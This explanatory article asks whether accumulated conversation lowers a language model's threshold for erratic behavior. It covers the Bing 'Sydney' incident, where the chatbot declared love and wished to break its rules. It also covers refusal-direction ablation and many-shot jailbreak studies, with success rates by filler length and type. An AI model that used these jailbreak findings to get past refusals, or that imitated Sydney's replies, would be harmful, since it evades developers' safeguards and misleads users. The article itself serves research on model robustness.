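# How accumulated conversation makes language models easier to tip into erratic behavior

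## How a conversation acts on a language model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots run on such models, and so do AI agents, which use software tools to carry out longer tasks. Users and researchers have reported that a model that answers steadily at the start of a conversation can change sharply many turns later, after a message that seems too minor to explain the change. The earlier turns may have reduced the amount of prompting needed to cause the change. They may also have had no such effect, and long conversations may simply give rare replies more chances to occur.

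### The Bing chatbot in February 2023

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft released a new version of Bing to a limited group of testers, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology (Microsoft, 2023). A week later Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked with it for two hours. He described the evening and printed the transcript in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023).

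Near the start, Roose asked whether there were any rules the chatbot wished it could change, and the answer was no. Roose then brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people hide and repress, and asked the chatbot to describe its own with as little filtering as possible. The reply was a list of wishes, including to break its rules and to be alive. After about an hour and more than forty messages, the replies had built up to the announcement of a secret, and Roose typed "yes! please tell me." The next reply gave the chatbot's name as Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it during development, and declared love for Roose. For much of the next hour, the replies kept returning to love whatever Roose asked about, including movies and programming languages. A request for help buying a rake got an ordinary search answer, but the declarations resumed two messages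 later.

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that, in testing, sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or let users provoke it into replies outside its intended tone. Fortune (2023) dates the post to 15 February, the day before Roose's article appeared. The post gave two reasons: very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes mirrored the user's tone. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the length and range of the conversation may have contributed, but did not know why the chatbot had produced the declaration.

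On 17 February 2023, Microsoft limited each Bing chat session to five turns, each consisting of one question and one reply (OnMSFT, *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session*, 2023). Microsoft said that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, and told users to clear the context after each session so that the model would not get confused (Microsoft, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*). It then raised the limit to six turns (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*) and, by the end of March, to twenty (Tech Newsday, *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit*, 2023).

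The case is a good reason to ask whether accumulated conversation matters, but it is poor evidence that it does. Roose admits he pushed the chatbot on purpose, so the transcript grew longer and stranger at the same time, and nobody sent the same closing messages in a fresh session for comparison. Microsoft's two explanations also differ, since the first is about length and the second is about content. Some of the tendency may have been there before the conversation began. Fortune (2023) reported that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had rattled users before the new Bing came out. *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (Pringle, 2023) describes other odd replies from the same week, in which the chatbot insisted to testers that the year was 2022 and told them to change their attitude, but it gives no session lengths, so these replies can't be linked to long conversations. A fall in complaints after the cap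 would not have settled much either, because Microsoft was updating the service in other ways during those days.

### What the model receives at each turn

Language models process text as tokens, each usually a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current chatbots use the transformer architecture, which takes in a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again, so a 300-token reply takes 300 runs.

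The model retains nothing between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so a developer's program has to send the full conversation history with every request. An option still in testing keeps the history on Anthropic's servers instead, but the history is still part of the model's input. The same page says that developers can write the earlier Claude replies in a transcript themselves. An experimenter can therefore change the earlier turns, keep the latest message the same and measure how the model's response changes.

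The context window is the maximum amount of text that a model can take into account at once, including the reply in progress. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory and gives sizes of up to a million tokens. The window holds the system prompt (instructions that the developer places before the conversation and that users often never see), the user's messages, any documents or tool results, and the model's own replies, each of which becomes input for the next turn. If the model is talkative, its replies can soon add up to more text than the user has typed. In the Bing transcript, one reply shortly before the declaration of love ended with three short questions asking whether Roose believed, trusted and liked the chatbot. Nearly every reply after the declaration ended with the same three questions. Every repetition was in the input when the model produced the next one,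 although the transcript alone can't show that the earlier ones caused the later ones.

The model may receive different text from what the user sees on the screen. Some chat products drop the oldest turns when the context window fills up, and others replace them with a summary. Memory features often work similarly. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents that write notes to a file outside the window and reload them later. A conversation of two hundred turns may therefore reach the model as one page of summary and the last dozen messages, and in that case the number of turns is a bad measure of how much context the model receives.

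A transformer is a stack of layers, and in each layer a step called attention moves information between tokens. For each token, attention assigns weights to that token and all earlier ones, then adds in a mixture of their information in proportion to the weights. A word from the first message can therefore influence the prediction of the latest word without passing through the turns between. Anthropic says models handle very long transcripts less precisely because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the transcript's length and because training data contain fewer long sequences than short ones.

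### Learning without a change in the weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, set during training. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* that, for a given architecture, experience can influence later behavior only through the weights or the context. An ordinary conversation doesn't change the weights, but there are exceptions in research. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) covers systems that keep learning after release, including some that adjust parts of the model while it processes a long text. Everything that follows concerns models with fixed weights.

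A language model's behavior can change a great deal even when its weights are fixed. When the change comes from examples or other text in the transcript, it is called in-context learning. Mirtaheri and colleagues measured this effect in agents. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, streams of related tasks, 109 in all, such as repairing faulty database queries, and placed records of its own earlier attempts in the context. With the weights frozen, the best version of this method raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Training the weights as well raised it only to 51.6%. But the records also led the agent to frequently skip inspecting the current task and verifying its work.

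There is even a formal sense in which context and training are interchangeable. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, compare what happens inside one transformer layer with and without the context. Let *a* be the list of numbers that the attention step produces for the latest token on its own, *a*₍C₎ the list it produces when the context is present, and *W* the weight matrix that acts on the list next. Then define a change to the weights as

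Δ*W* = *W*(*a*₍C₎ − *a*) *a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

Multiplying out gives (*W* + Δ*W*)*a* = *W a*₍C₎, so the layer with its original weights and the context produces exactly the same output as the layer with slightly altered weights and no context. The computer never actually alters the weights, and the equivalent change disappears once the text is gone. This does not prove that reading a transcript resembles training on it. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the update takes the form of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, largely as a matter of algebra, and their experiments use simple linear functions. But the result does show that a model can behave differently at turn 80 than at turn 1 even though its weights are the same.

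### Activations and refusal

A model's activations are the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The text and the weights determine them. Any "state" that a fixed-weight model seems to be in late in a conversation must therefore lie in the transcript or in the activations computed from it, so copying the transcript into a new session copies the state too.

Researchers have closely studied the part of this internal state involved in refusal, because it matters for safety. After the main training run, developers train chat models further to follow instructions but refuse harmful ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They averaged each model's activations over a set of harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference.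 The result is a direction in the space of activations, and how far an activation extends along it tracks whether the model will refuse. Removing the component along this direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues studied three small models from 2024 or earlier. They computed separate directions for 11 kinds of prompt, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, and found that many of the directions differ considerably. Yet strengthening any one of them had much the same effect, making the models refuse more harmful and harmless prompts alike. The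 choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites further evidence that models have separate internal signals for recognizing a harmful request and for refusing it, so the first can persist when the second fails.

Refusal depends on a quantity that varies by degree, even though it looks like a yes-or-no matter from outside. In principle, a long conversation could gradually lower that quantity without changing the replies, until a slight further push changed them. This remains a hypothesis, because Arditi et al. and Joad et al. worked with single instructions and did not measure how a long preceding conversation affects the refusal direction.

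### What counts as erratic

A model's behavior is erratic, as the term is used here, when it changes out of proportion to the latest message. Switching entirely to French isn't erratic if the user has just asked for the next answer in French. The declaration of love after "yes! please tell me." is a better candidate, though the model had promised a secret in its previous reply.

To judge whether a response is proportionate to the latest message, an experimenter can send that message many times after a long background context and many times after a short, neutral one, and count how often the behavior appears in each case. The background context is everything in the transcript before the latest message: the instructions, the earlier user turns and the model's own replies. A fair test of the Bing case would keep the offer of a secret, since Roose's answer makes no sense without it, and cut the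 hour of conversation before it. If the declaration appeared just as often, the hour had not mattered, but if it became rare, the earlier turns had helped the same small message reach the threshold, the strength of prompting at which a behavior occurs half the time.

Models can also simply forget earlier parts of a long conversation. An instruction from the third turn may stop having any effect by the eightieth, and a fact from an early document may go missing from a late answer. Developers call this decline "context rot", and Anthropic describes it as gradual. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes that models still fail to use information that lies inside their context window. Forgetting makes a model less accurate, but it doesn't by itself explain a new and persistent theme like the one in Roose's transcript. In practice, though, forgetting can be hard to distinguish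 from erratic behavior. If a model stops following the system prompt instruction that kept it polite, for example, its behavior will look erratic.

Random variation also has to be ruled out. The software draws each token by chance, so the same model can reply differently to the same transcript. For this reason, Mirtaheri and colleagues ran 16 attempts at each task from an identical context and identical weights, and scored the share that succeeded. A published conversation is a single draw, and usually one that somebody picked because it was strange. Long sessions are also more likely to contain a bizarre reply by chance. If every reply had a 1% chance of being bizarre, whatever came before it, a five-turn session would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one, and a fifty-turn session about a 40% chance. Long sessions would look much more dangerous, and a cap on turns would appear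 to work, even though the context had no effect. If earlier turns do matter, the rate of bizarre replies to the same message has to rise as the conversation accumulates.

If a model produces an odd reply by chance, that reply becomes part of the transcript, and every later prediction depends on it. Two runs of the same conversation can therefore diverge early and stay different.

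## What it means for context to lower a threshold

A claim that long conversations make a language model easier to tip can mean any of four things, which people often confuse. Drift is a change in behavior as context accumulates with no cue present. A cue is the small piece of text whose effect an experimenter measures. In an additive shift, context moves the model closer to switching behavior, but the cue's effect doesn't change. In sensitization, context makes the cue's effect stronger. With repeated chances, context has no effect, but a longer conversation has more turns, and any of them could go wrong.

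Plotting how often a behavior occurs against the strength of the cue separates the four. In the Bing case, the behavior could be a declaration of love and the cue the user's final message. An experimenter could write versions of that message in increasing strength, from a request for a weather forecast to a direct question about the chatbot's feelings for the user, then send each one many times after the same background context and plot how often a declaration follows.

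Perception researchers draw the same kind of graph when they vary the brightness of a light and count how often people report seeing it. They often fit an S-shaped curve to the results. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) describes the parts of this curve. A shift parameter sets the threshold. A lapse rate at the lower end accounts for reports of a light that isn't there, and another at the upper end accounts for failures to report a bright one. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) treats the slope as a separate parameter, which can change while the halfway point stays the same.

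The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a behavior occurs divided by the probability that it doesn't. Log-odds of zero mean a 50% probability, and each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Cue strength can be measured in the same unit, so a cue of strength 2 adds 2 to the log-odds in a fresh conversation.

### A worked example

Suppose that in a fresh conversation with no cue, the log-odds of a declaration are −6, which is a probability of 0.25%, or about one reply in 400. A cue of strength 2 raises the log-odds to −4 and the probability to 1.8%, so most users who send it will notice nothing odd.

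If an hour of intimate conversation precedes the same message and adds 5 to the log-odds, then without the cue the log-odds are −1 and the probability is 27%. The cue still adds 2, which brings the log-odds to +1 and the probability to 73%. The cue strength needed to reach 50% has fallen from 6 to 1. The cue multiplies the odds by about 7.4 with or without the earlier conversation, but it adds 46 percentage points to the probability with it and only 1.6 without it. The larger increase therefore doesn't by itself show that the long conversation put the model into a special state in which it overreacts.

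In general,

log-odds = *b* + *a* + *k* × *c*

where *b* is the baseline, *c* the strength of the cue, *a* what the context adds by itself, and *k* the factor by which the context multiplies the cue's effect. In a fresh conversation, *a* is 0 and *k* is 1. The threshold is the value of *c* that makes the total zero, which is −(*b* + *a*)/*k*. An additive shift raises *a*, sensitization raises *k*, and a real conversation could do both.

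| What the context does | No cue | Cue of 1 | Cue of 2 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeated chances only) | 0.25% | 0.67% | 1.8% | 6 |
| Raises the floor to 10% (drift, little else) | 10% | 11% | 12% | 5.8 |
| Adds 5 (additive shift) | 27% | 50% | 73% | 1 |
| Multiplies the cue's effect by 6 (sensitization) | 0.25% | 50% | 99.75% | 1 |

The additive shift and the sensitization in the table give the same threshold, so measuring the threshold alone can't distinguish them. They differ in how the model replies without a cue. After the additive shift, more than a quarter of those replies are strange. After the sensitization, the model looks as steady without a cue as it did on the first turn, but a modest cue makes it switch almost every time.

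An additive shift always brings some drift, but drift doesn't have to move the threshold much. In the second row of the table, the context causes a declaration in one reply out of ten whatever the user writes, and the threshold barely changes. *Drift No More?* (2025) uses "drift" differently, to mean a gradual departure from the goal of the conversation. It measures how far a model's token probabilities diverge from those of a reference model given the same history. Drift measured this way did not grow without limit, but the measure would not detect a change that both models share.

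Some behaviors have no threshold in this sense. If a model refuses 60% of the time no matter how strong the cue is, the curve levels off at 40% and never reaches 50%.

### Why a large jump proves little

Context and stimulus can also add up in log-odds when people read. In an experiment by Tulving and colleagues, people read either eight words of a sentence, such as "We all like jam made from strawberries and", or only the last four. They then tried to identify the next word, in this case *raspberries*, which appeared for between 0 and 120 milliseconds. *Integrating probabilistic models of perception and interactive neural networks* reprints John Morton's graph of the results. The curves for the long and short contexts run parallel on a log-odds scale, so the longer context raised the log-odds of identifying the word by the same amount at every exposure time. Bayes' theorem gives the same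 additive rule when context and stimulus are independent pieces of evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fitted a model of this kind to language models.

Two influences can add up on one scale but reinforce each other on another. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a paper on people's tendency to believe statements they have met before, makes this point about any analysis that converts probabilities to another scale. Anyone who claims sensitization therefore has to specify the scale on which they measured it.

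Log-odds are a natural choice for language models because a model's last step turns a score for each token into a probability, and the log-odds between two tokens equal the difference between their scores. For a declaration of love, which takes many tokens, using log-odds is more of a convention. The experimenter must also keep the temperature fixed. This setting divides the scores to control how random the choice of token is. In a choice between two tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would turn log-odds of −6 into −3 and halve the effect of every cue, even with the same transcript.

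Whether a shift is measured in probability or log-odds also affects how to interpret experimental results. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier conversation moved answers by an average of 13.5 percentage points where the model had been most uncertain in the fresh conversation, and by 4 points where its fresh answers had all agreed. Temkit suggests that the conversation has more influence when the model's own evidence is weak. That may be right, but a constant shift in log-odds would also change the probability more for uncertain answers. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 1.8% only to 4.7%.

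### More turns, more chances

As the Bing example showed, long sessions can go wrong more often even if context has no effect. If every turn has a 2% chance of failure, the chance of getting through 50 turns without a failure is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so 64% of fifty-turn conversations contain at least one. By turn 35, a conversation is more likely than not to have had a failure, even though turn 35 is no riskier than turn 1 and the curve of behavior against cue strength hasn't moved.

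Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live or machines run, provides the tools for this problem. The hazard *h* at a given turn is the probability of failing there among conversations that have not failed yet. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, give the rule that links it to the probability *S* of getting through *t* turns:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

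Total failures rise with conversation length even if the hazard is constant, so a graph of total failures is weak evidence about the effect of context, and a graph of the hazard is more informative.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, tested eight models, mostly small or from earlier generations, on a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could eat its one marshmallow and stop, or keep waiting for two. They estimated the hazard at each step, meaning the chance that an agent still waiting would eat the marshmallow then. The hazard stayed nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, spiked at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and had two peaks for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. Across all 84,540 runs, the first step was by far the riskiest. At that step, 6.2% of agents ate the marshmallow, while the later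 failures work out to about 0.7% of the remaining agents per step.

A late peak looks more like an effect of accumulated context, but the countdown could also explain it, because the agents received the current step number at every turn. In an ordinary conversation, the user's messages change too. The hazard may rise because the user applies more pressure, even if the model's threshold stays the same.

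A falling hazard can also mislead, because the conversations most prone to failure drop out first. Suppose that half of all conversations have a 10% risk on every turn and the rest have none. The overall hazard falls from 5% on the first turn to 2.8% on the tenth, even though the risk within each conversation stays the same. This could explain an odd result from Li and colleagues, who pressured nine models over up to eight follow-up messages. Abrupt changes in meaning from one user message to the next were associated with a higher hazard, but a large running total of such changes was associated with a lower one. Li and colleagues suggest that the models adapt in conversations that survive several changes, but those conversations may have been less prone to failure from the start.

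### The experiment that would separate them

A good test pairs every background context with every version of the final message, keeping the wording of each version the same across backgrounds. The backgrounds should include an empty one, the conversation suspected of lowering the threshold, and neutral text of the same length as that conversation. The final messages should range from one with no cue to one with a cue strong enough to trigger the behavior in a fresh conversation. Some of the experiments on harmful requests discussed later keep the final request fixed, but a single request tests only one cue strength.

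The experimenter then compares the curves for the suspect conversation and the neutral text. If the suspect curve lies to the left and runs parallel in log-odds, the context has caused an additive shift. A steeper curve indicates sensitization. If the suspect curve is higher where the cue is absent or weak but reaches 50% at nearly the same cue strength, the context has mostly caused drift. If the two curves coincide, having more chances to go wrong is enough to explain why long conversations do so more often.

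Choosing a neutral text for comparison is difficult. In Temkit, a history with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers moved the models' answers by about 10 percentage points from the fresh conversation, and a history with nine "no" answers out of ten moved them by about 11. If the mostly-"no" history had been compared only with a fresh conversation, the "no" answers would have seemed responsible for the whole effect, even though the balanced history had almost as large an effect. The direction of the change is less clear. Temkit describes it as a shift toward "no", but under its own formula the negative scores mean fewer "no" answers. When Temkit read the probabilities directly in two small models, "yes" became more likely after both mostly-"yes" and mostly-"no" histories.

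Neutral text also pushes the instructions further from the final message. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (Hankache, Acheampong et al., 2025) tested models of the GPT-4o generation on 198 graduate-level science questions. When the instructions came first and were followed by up to 64,000 tokens of questions and answers on subjects such as history and law, Gemini Flash's accuracy fell from 48% to 13%. Repeating the instructions just before the science question brought it back to 44%. The low scores came mainly from answers in the wrong format. An experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of a conversation's content therefore has to keep the instructions at the same distance from the final message in both long backgrounds, or repeat them at the end of each.

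Rare behavior takes many runs to detect. Temkit ran each condition ten times, which is reasonable for a yes-or-no question, but at the 0.25% baseline in the worked example, it would take about 1,200 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior once. If the first token settles the answer, the experimenter can read that token's probability instead of counting replies. Temkit's study includes many parts of the full design, such as repeated runs, fixed test questions and several history lengths, but not a graded cue, so it can show that history matters but not whether history adds to the cue's effect or multiplies it.

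The last step is to remove the context and see whether the behavior returns to its baseline rate. *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025) compared chat models' answers to a series of questions, asked either in one continuous conversation or with a fresh context for each question, and counted the recurring motifs. Over a whole session, 96.4% of the pattern remained with fresh contexts, so it depended little on the accumulated conversation. In the first narrative answer after a change of topic, only 75.2% of the motifs remained, so history did matter there, but mostly by amplifying something already present.

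Removing parts of the context separately would show more about what sustains the behavior. An experimenter can replace the model's earlier replies with bland ones and leave the user's messages unchanged. If the behavior stops, the original replies were sustaining it. The experimenter can also remove the cue but keep everything after it, to test whether the behavior now continues without the cue.

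### Clean transcripts and hidden history

A model with fixed weights works only from the text it receives, so an earlier conversation can't affect the next reply once it has been removed from that text. If a behavior remains after a reset, either it didn't need the earlier conversation or the reset was incomplete.

Developers have several ways to carry context forward without resending a readable transcript. OpenAI can store a conversation and add it to later requests automatically. Its reasoning models also produce encrypted records of their reasoning, which a developer can return to the model on the next turn. Two requests could therefore contain the same visible messages but give the model different input. Memory features have the same effect when a user opens a new chat.

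Replacing older turns with a summary, which developers call compaction, also complicates the test. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary. The summary might leave out the exchanges that had moved the model toward erratic behavior, or it might preserve them in concentrated form, for example by recording that the user and the assistant have grown close. Either way, it is a new background context with its own effect on the curve, which the experimenter has to measure separately. OpenAI's version is encrypted and not meant for people to read, so an experimenter can't check what it contains. The safest reset starts from an empty context with memory off.

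Even then, the provider may have changed the model. Temkit warns that the model behind some names can be updated without notice. Alternating between long and empty contexts on the same day protects against this better than testing all the long ones first.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a user asks a model to play a villain in an interactive story, and after forty turns the model answers a mild insult from the hero with a threat. It would answer the same insult politely in a fresh conversation, so the context has lowered the threshold for threats. The behavior still isn't erratic, because the user asked for a villain. In the marshmallow experiment, an agent's odds of eating the marshmallow at a given step were 8.65 times as high when it played a child as when it played an adult. This difference of about 2.2 in log-odds is slightly larger than the effect of the cue in the worked example, but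 impatience is a reasonable way to play a child. A better test for the villain is a message from outside the story, such as a question about a tax form. If the model answers that with a threat too, the context has lowered the threshold for something the user didn't request. Comparing forty turns of play with a single request for the same role would show whether the length of the story mattered.

A justified change of mind also meets the definitions. For example, a user might spend ten turns presenting test results that contradict the model's diagnosis, then write "are you sure?" and get a reversal. The context made a weak prompt sufficient to change the answer, but a good doctor would have reversed too. The curve describes how behavior depends on context and cue, so judging whether a change was reasonable requires a separate standard. Li and colleagues used questions with known answers, kept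 only conversations in which the first answer was correct, and counted changes from that answer, so none of the reversals they counted could be an improvement.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 27.2% change on political questions for Grok 4 after in-depth reading. Because political questions rarely have an agreed correct answer, this figure alone doesn't show whether the model had good reason to change. Researchers could test this by varying the quality of the arguments while keeping their length and conclusion the same. If bad arguments moved the model as far as good ones, it would be hard to call the change justified.

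The definitions are hardest to apply to a cue that only makes sense because of earlier turns. OpenAI's documentation uses the message "Explain why this is funny" after a request for a joke. In an empty conversation there is no joke to explain, so the message has no meaningful baseline strength. As with Roose's "yes! please tell me.", the practical answer is to treat the final message and the few turns that give it meaning as one cue, keep that block the same, and vary only what comes before it. The tester has to judge where the block begins, and a longer block leaves less of the conversation to test.

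An agreed code word is a more extreme version. Suppose a user writes on the third turn that "lantern" means "answer in French from now on". The word then goes from barely affecting the chance of a French reply to nearly guaranteeing one. The cue's own effect in log-odds has grown greatly, which is sensitization by definition, although the model has only followed an instruction.

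## Many-shot prompts: does content or length do the work?

Much of the controlled evidence that context makes models easier to tip comes from jailbreaks, prompts that lead a model to give answers its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks suit controlled experiments because a refusal is easy to recognize and the experimenter can write the entire transcript. In a many-shot jailbreak, the transcript is a single long prompt containing many example exchanges, or shots, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, followed by the tester's own harmful question. The model replies only once, so if it gives harmful answers more often after longer prompts, the reason can't be that it had more chances to do so.

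### Hundreds of examples before one question

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues had a model without safety training write the example exchanges. They shuffled these and sent them, with a final question, to Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, all now several generations old. Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, with up to 256 examples and prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. Some final questions broke AI companies' usage policies, and some were yes-or-no questions that probed for traits such as psychopathy. Others were innocent questions that tested whether the model would answer with an insult.

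The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, here judged by Claude 2.0 with a different prompt. For questions about deception, the rate was 0.4% after one example, 1% after 8, 18% after 32, 51% after 128 and 73% after 205. For violent or hateful requests, it reached only 39% after 205 examples, while for insults it passed 50% after about 8. The final questions were the same at every length, so the growing context caused the rise. But each question had only one version, so these results can't separate an additive shift from sensitization.

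A long run of harmful exchanges was not enough by itself, because the choice of examples mattered too. When the examples were all about discrimination, Claude 2.0 did not go on to answer questions about deception. When they came from every category except deception, it answered those questions about as often as when the topics matched. For most other categories, leaving the category out of the examples reduced the success rate somewhat.

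Anil and colleagues also read the models' probabilities directly and found that they followed a simple rule:

−log *P* = *C* × *n*⁻ᵅ + *K*

*P* is the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer, and *n* is the number of examples. The left side is an average over many questions, and *C*, *α* and *K* are constants fitted to the data. If *K* is zero, every doubling of *n* divides −log *P* by the same factor, 2ᵅ, which makes the rule a power law. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a larger *α* and so needed fewer examples. Further safety training raised *C* but hardly changed *α*.

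Results on six sets of ordinary questions, including logic problems and trivia, also followed power laws. The researchers take this as some evidence that the attack works through the same mechanisms as in-context learning. The curve's shape only weakly supports this, because their appendix derives a power law from two different simplified mechanisms, and a Bayesian account that treats the examples as evidence arrives at a switching point by another route. The better argument is that the attack, like ordinary in-context learning, needs only examples.

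Anil et al. mention the Bing chatbot as a case of behavior drifting over a long conversation. Unlike in that conversation, another model wrote all the assistant's earlier replies in their prompts. The results therefore show what a model does after reading a transcript of misbehavior, but not how likely it is to produce one itself.

### How a smooth curve can look like a jump

Suppose a harmful answer is a single word, such as "yes" to a question about whether deceiving people is fine. Let *C* be 20, *α* be 1 and *K* be 0, values invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

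| Examples | −log *P* | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 in 490 million | −20 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.005% | −10 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% | −5 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 8% | −2.4 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 29% | −0.9 |
| 32 | 0.63 | 54% | +0.1 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 73% | +1.0 |

The rate of harmful answers can jump suddenly without any sudden change in the model. Someone who tries 256 questions will almost certainly see no harmful answers with one or two examples in the prompt, and only one or two harmful answers with four examples. With 32 examples, more than half the answers are harmful. On a graph, the rate looks flat and then rises sharply. In log-odds, however, the first doubling of the number of examples adds 10, the second adds 5, and each later one adds less than the one before. Most of the change happens while the rate is still too close to zero to measure.

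Longer answers complicate this because *P* is the probability of the exact text, which is always tiny for an answer of several paragraphs. For requests that broke usage policies, −log *P* was still in the hundreds at example counts where Claude 2.0 was already giving harmful answers, because such answers can be worded in countless ways. The examples also show the model the usual length, layout and tone of the answers, so the probability of a given text can rise even if the model is no more likely to comply. In a later study of Llama-3.1-8B by Kim et al., the probability of harmful answers rose steadily with more examples, but the success rate stayed near zero at most lengths. The power law is therefore good evidence that context changes a model's predictions, but only the success rates show whether the model complies.

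### Filling the context with something else

Adding harmful examples to a prompt also makes it longer. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of content and length in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, an equal mixture of the two, one exchange repeated hundreds of times, essays, or meaningless dummy Latin. They then added one of 50 harmful requests, having excluded any request that a model answered without examples. The main experiments used Llama and Qwen models from 2024, whose weights anyone can download.

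Each prompt also began with an instruction to be a helpful chatbot, an instruction that assigned the model a role without safety rules, or a known jailbreak text. With the role instruction or the jailbreak text, the success rate often rose at around 500 to 1,000 tokens and fell as the context grew, then in some models rose again near the maximum length. With the role instruction and harmful examples, Llama-3.1-70B complied with 3% of requests after no examples and 49% after two. The rate stayed at or below 5% between 16 and 256 examples, then reached 88% at 512. A success rate that followed a steady power law would not have this long dip.

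Harmless or meaningless filler often worked as well as harmful examples, and sometimes better. In Llama-3.1-8B, again with the role instruction, harmful examples of about 250 tokens each never raised the success rate above 10%, while harmless examples of the same length reached 22%. A single harmful example of about 1,000 tokens reached 30%, but essays and dummy Latin text each passed 40% at some lengths. Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor and models pick up a general tendency to respond rather than a harmful pattern.

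The paper's best evidence that length matters comes from changing the size of the examples. With 128 long harmful examples that filled Qwen2.5-7B's 128,000-token context, the attack succeeded 92% of the time. With 128 shorter examples, totaling about 32,000 tokens, it succeeded 4% of the time. With 2,048 very short examples that again filled the context, it succeeded 64% of the time. For this model, the number of examples matters less than the amount of text.

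### Does length explain it?

If success depended mostly on length, different fillers of the same length should have similar success rates. The table shows these rates at about 128,000 tokens with the role instruction.

| Filler | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied harmful exchanges | 87% | 14% | 0% | 88% |
| Varied harmless exchanges | 71% | 4% | 2% | 33% |
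| Essays | 68% | 16% | 0% | 15% |
| Dummy Latin as questions and answers | 10% | 12% | 4% | 76% |
| Dummy Latin as prose | 18% | 27% | 5% | 95% |
| One harmful exchange, repeated | 4% | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| One harmless exchange, repeated | 8% | 0% | 1% | 85% |

At the same length, the rate in Qwen2.5-7B ranges from 4% to 87% depending on the kind of text. Varied, meaningful text works on this model and repetition doesn't, whether or not the text is harmful. Llama-3.1-70B is vulnerable to repetition and dummy Latin but fairly resistant to essays. Llama-3.1-8B resists everything at this length. Harmful content isn't necessary, as Kim et al. say, but length isn't sufficient, and the choice of model makes as much difference as content and length.

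The first phase is even harder to explain by length. A single harmless exchange of about 250 tokens raised the success rate in Llama-3.1-70B from 3% to 83%. With essays as filler, the rate was still about 3% at 512 tokens and reached 86% only at about 4,000. So the question-and-answer format seems to matter, perhaps because it shows the model an assistant that answers whatever it is asked. Adding more harmless exchanges reversed the effect, and the rate was zero after 256 of them.

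A test on Llama-3.1-8B suggests why harmless examples can jailbreak a model better than harmful ones. Before the model was trained as an assistant, harmful examples raised the attack's success rate and harmless ones did little. After that training, the pattern reversed. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaks, so a run of harmful exchanges may have come to trigger refusals. If this explanation is right, harmful content affected both models, making the trained Llama more likely to refuse and Claude 2.0, which came out before Anil et al. described the attack, more likely to comply.

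The two studies also disagree about whether varied topics work better than a single one. Kim et al. found no consistent advantage for variety, and they suggest that the source of the examples may explain the difference. They took most of their examples from public datasets, which may have been in the models' training data, while Anil et al. generated new ones. Neither study tested this explanation by swapping the sources.

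### Does length make a cue stronger?

Kim et al.'s main comparisons used an instruction that already pushed the models toward compliance. With the ordinary helpful instruction, the models refused almost everything until the context was nearly full. The compliance instruction may therefore be a cue whose effect grows with context length, which would be sensitization. An instruction at the start of a prompt is strictly part of the background context, but it can stand in for the cue here because the researchers varied it while keeping the rest the same.

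With harmful examples, the gap between the two instructions grew only at the very beginning.

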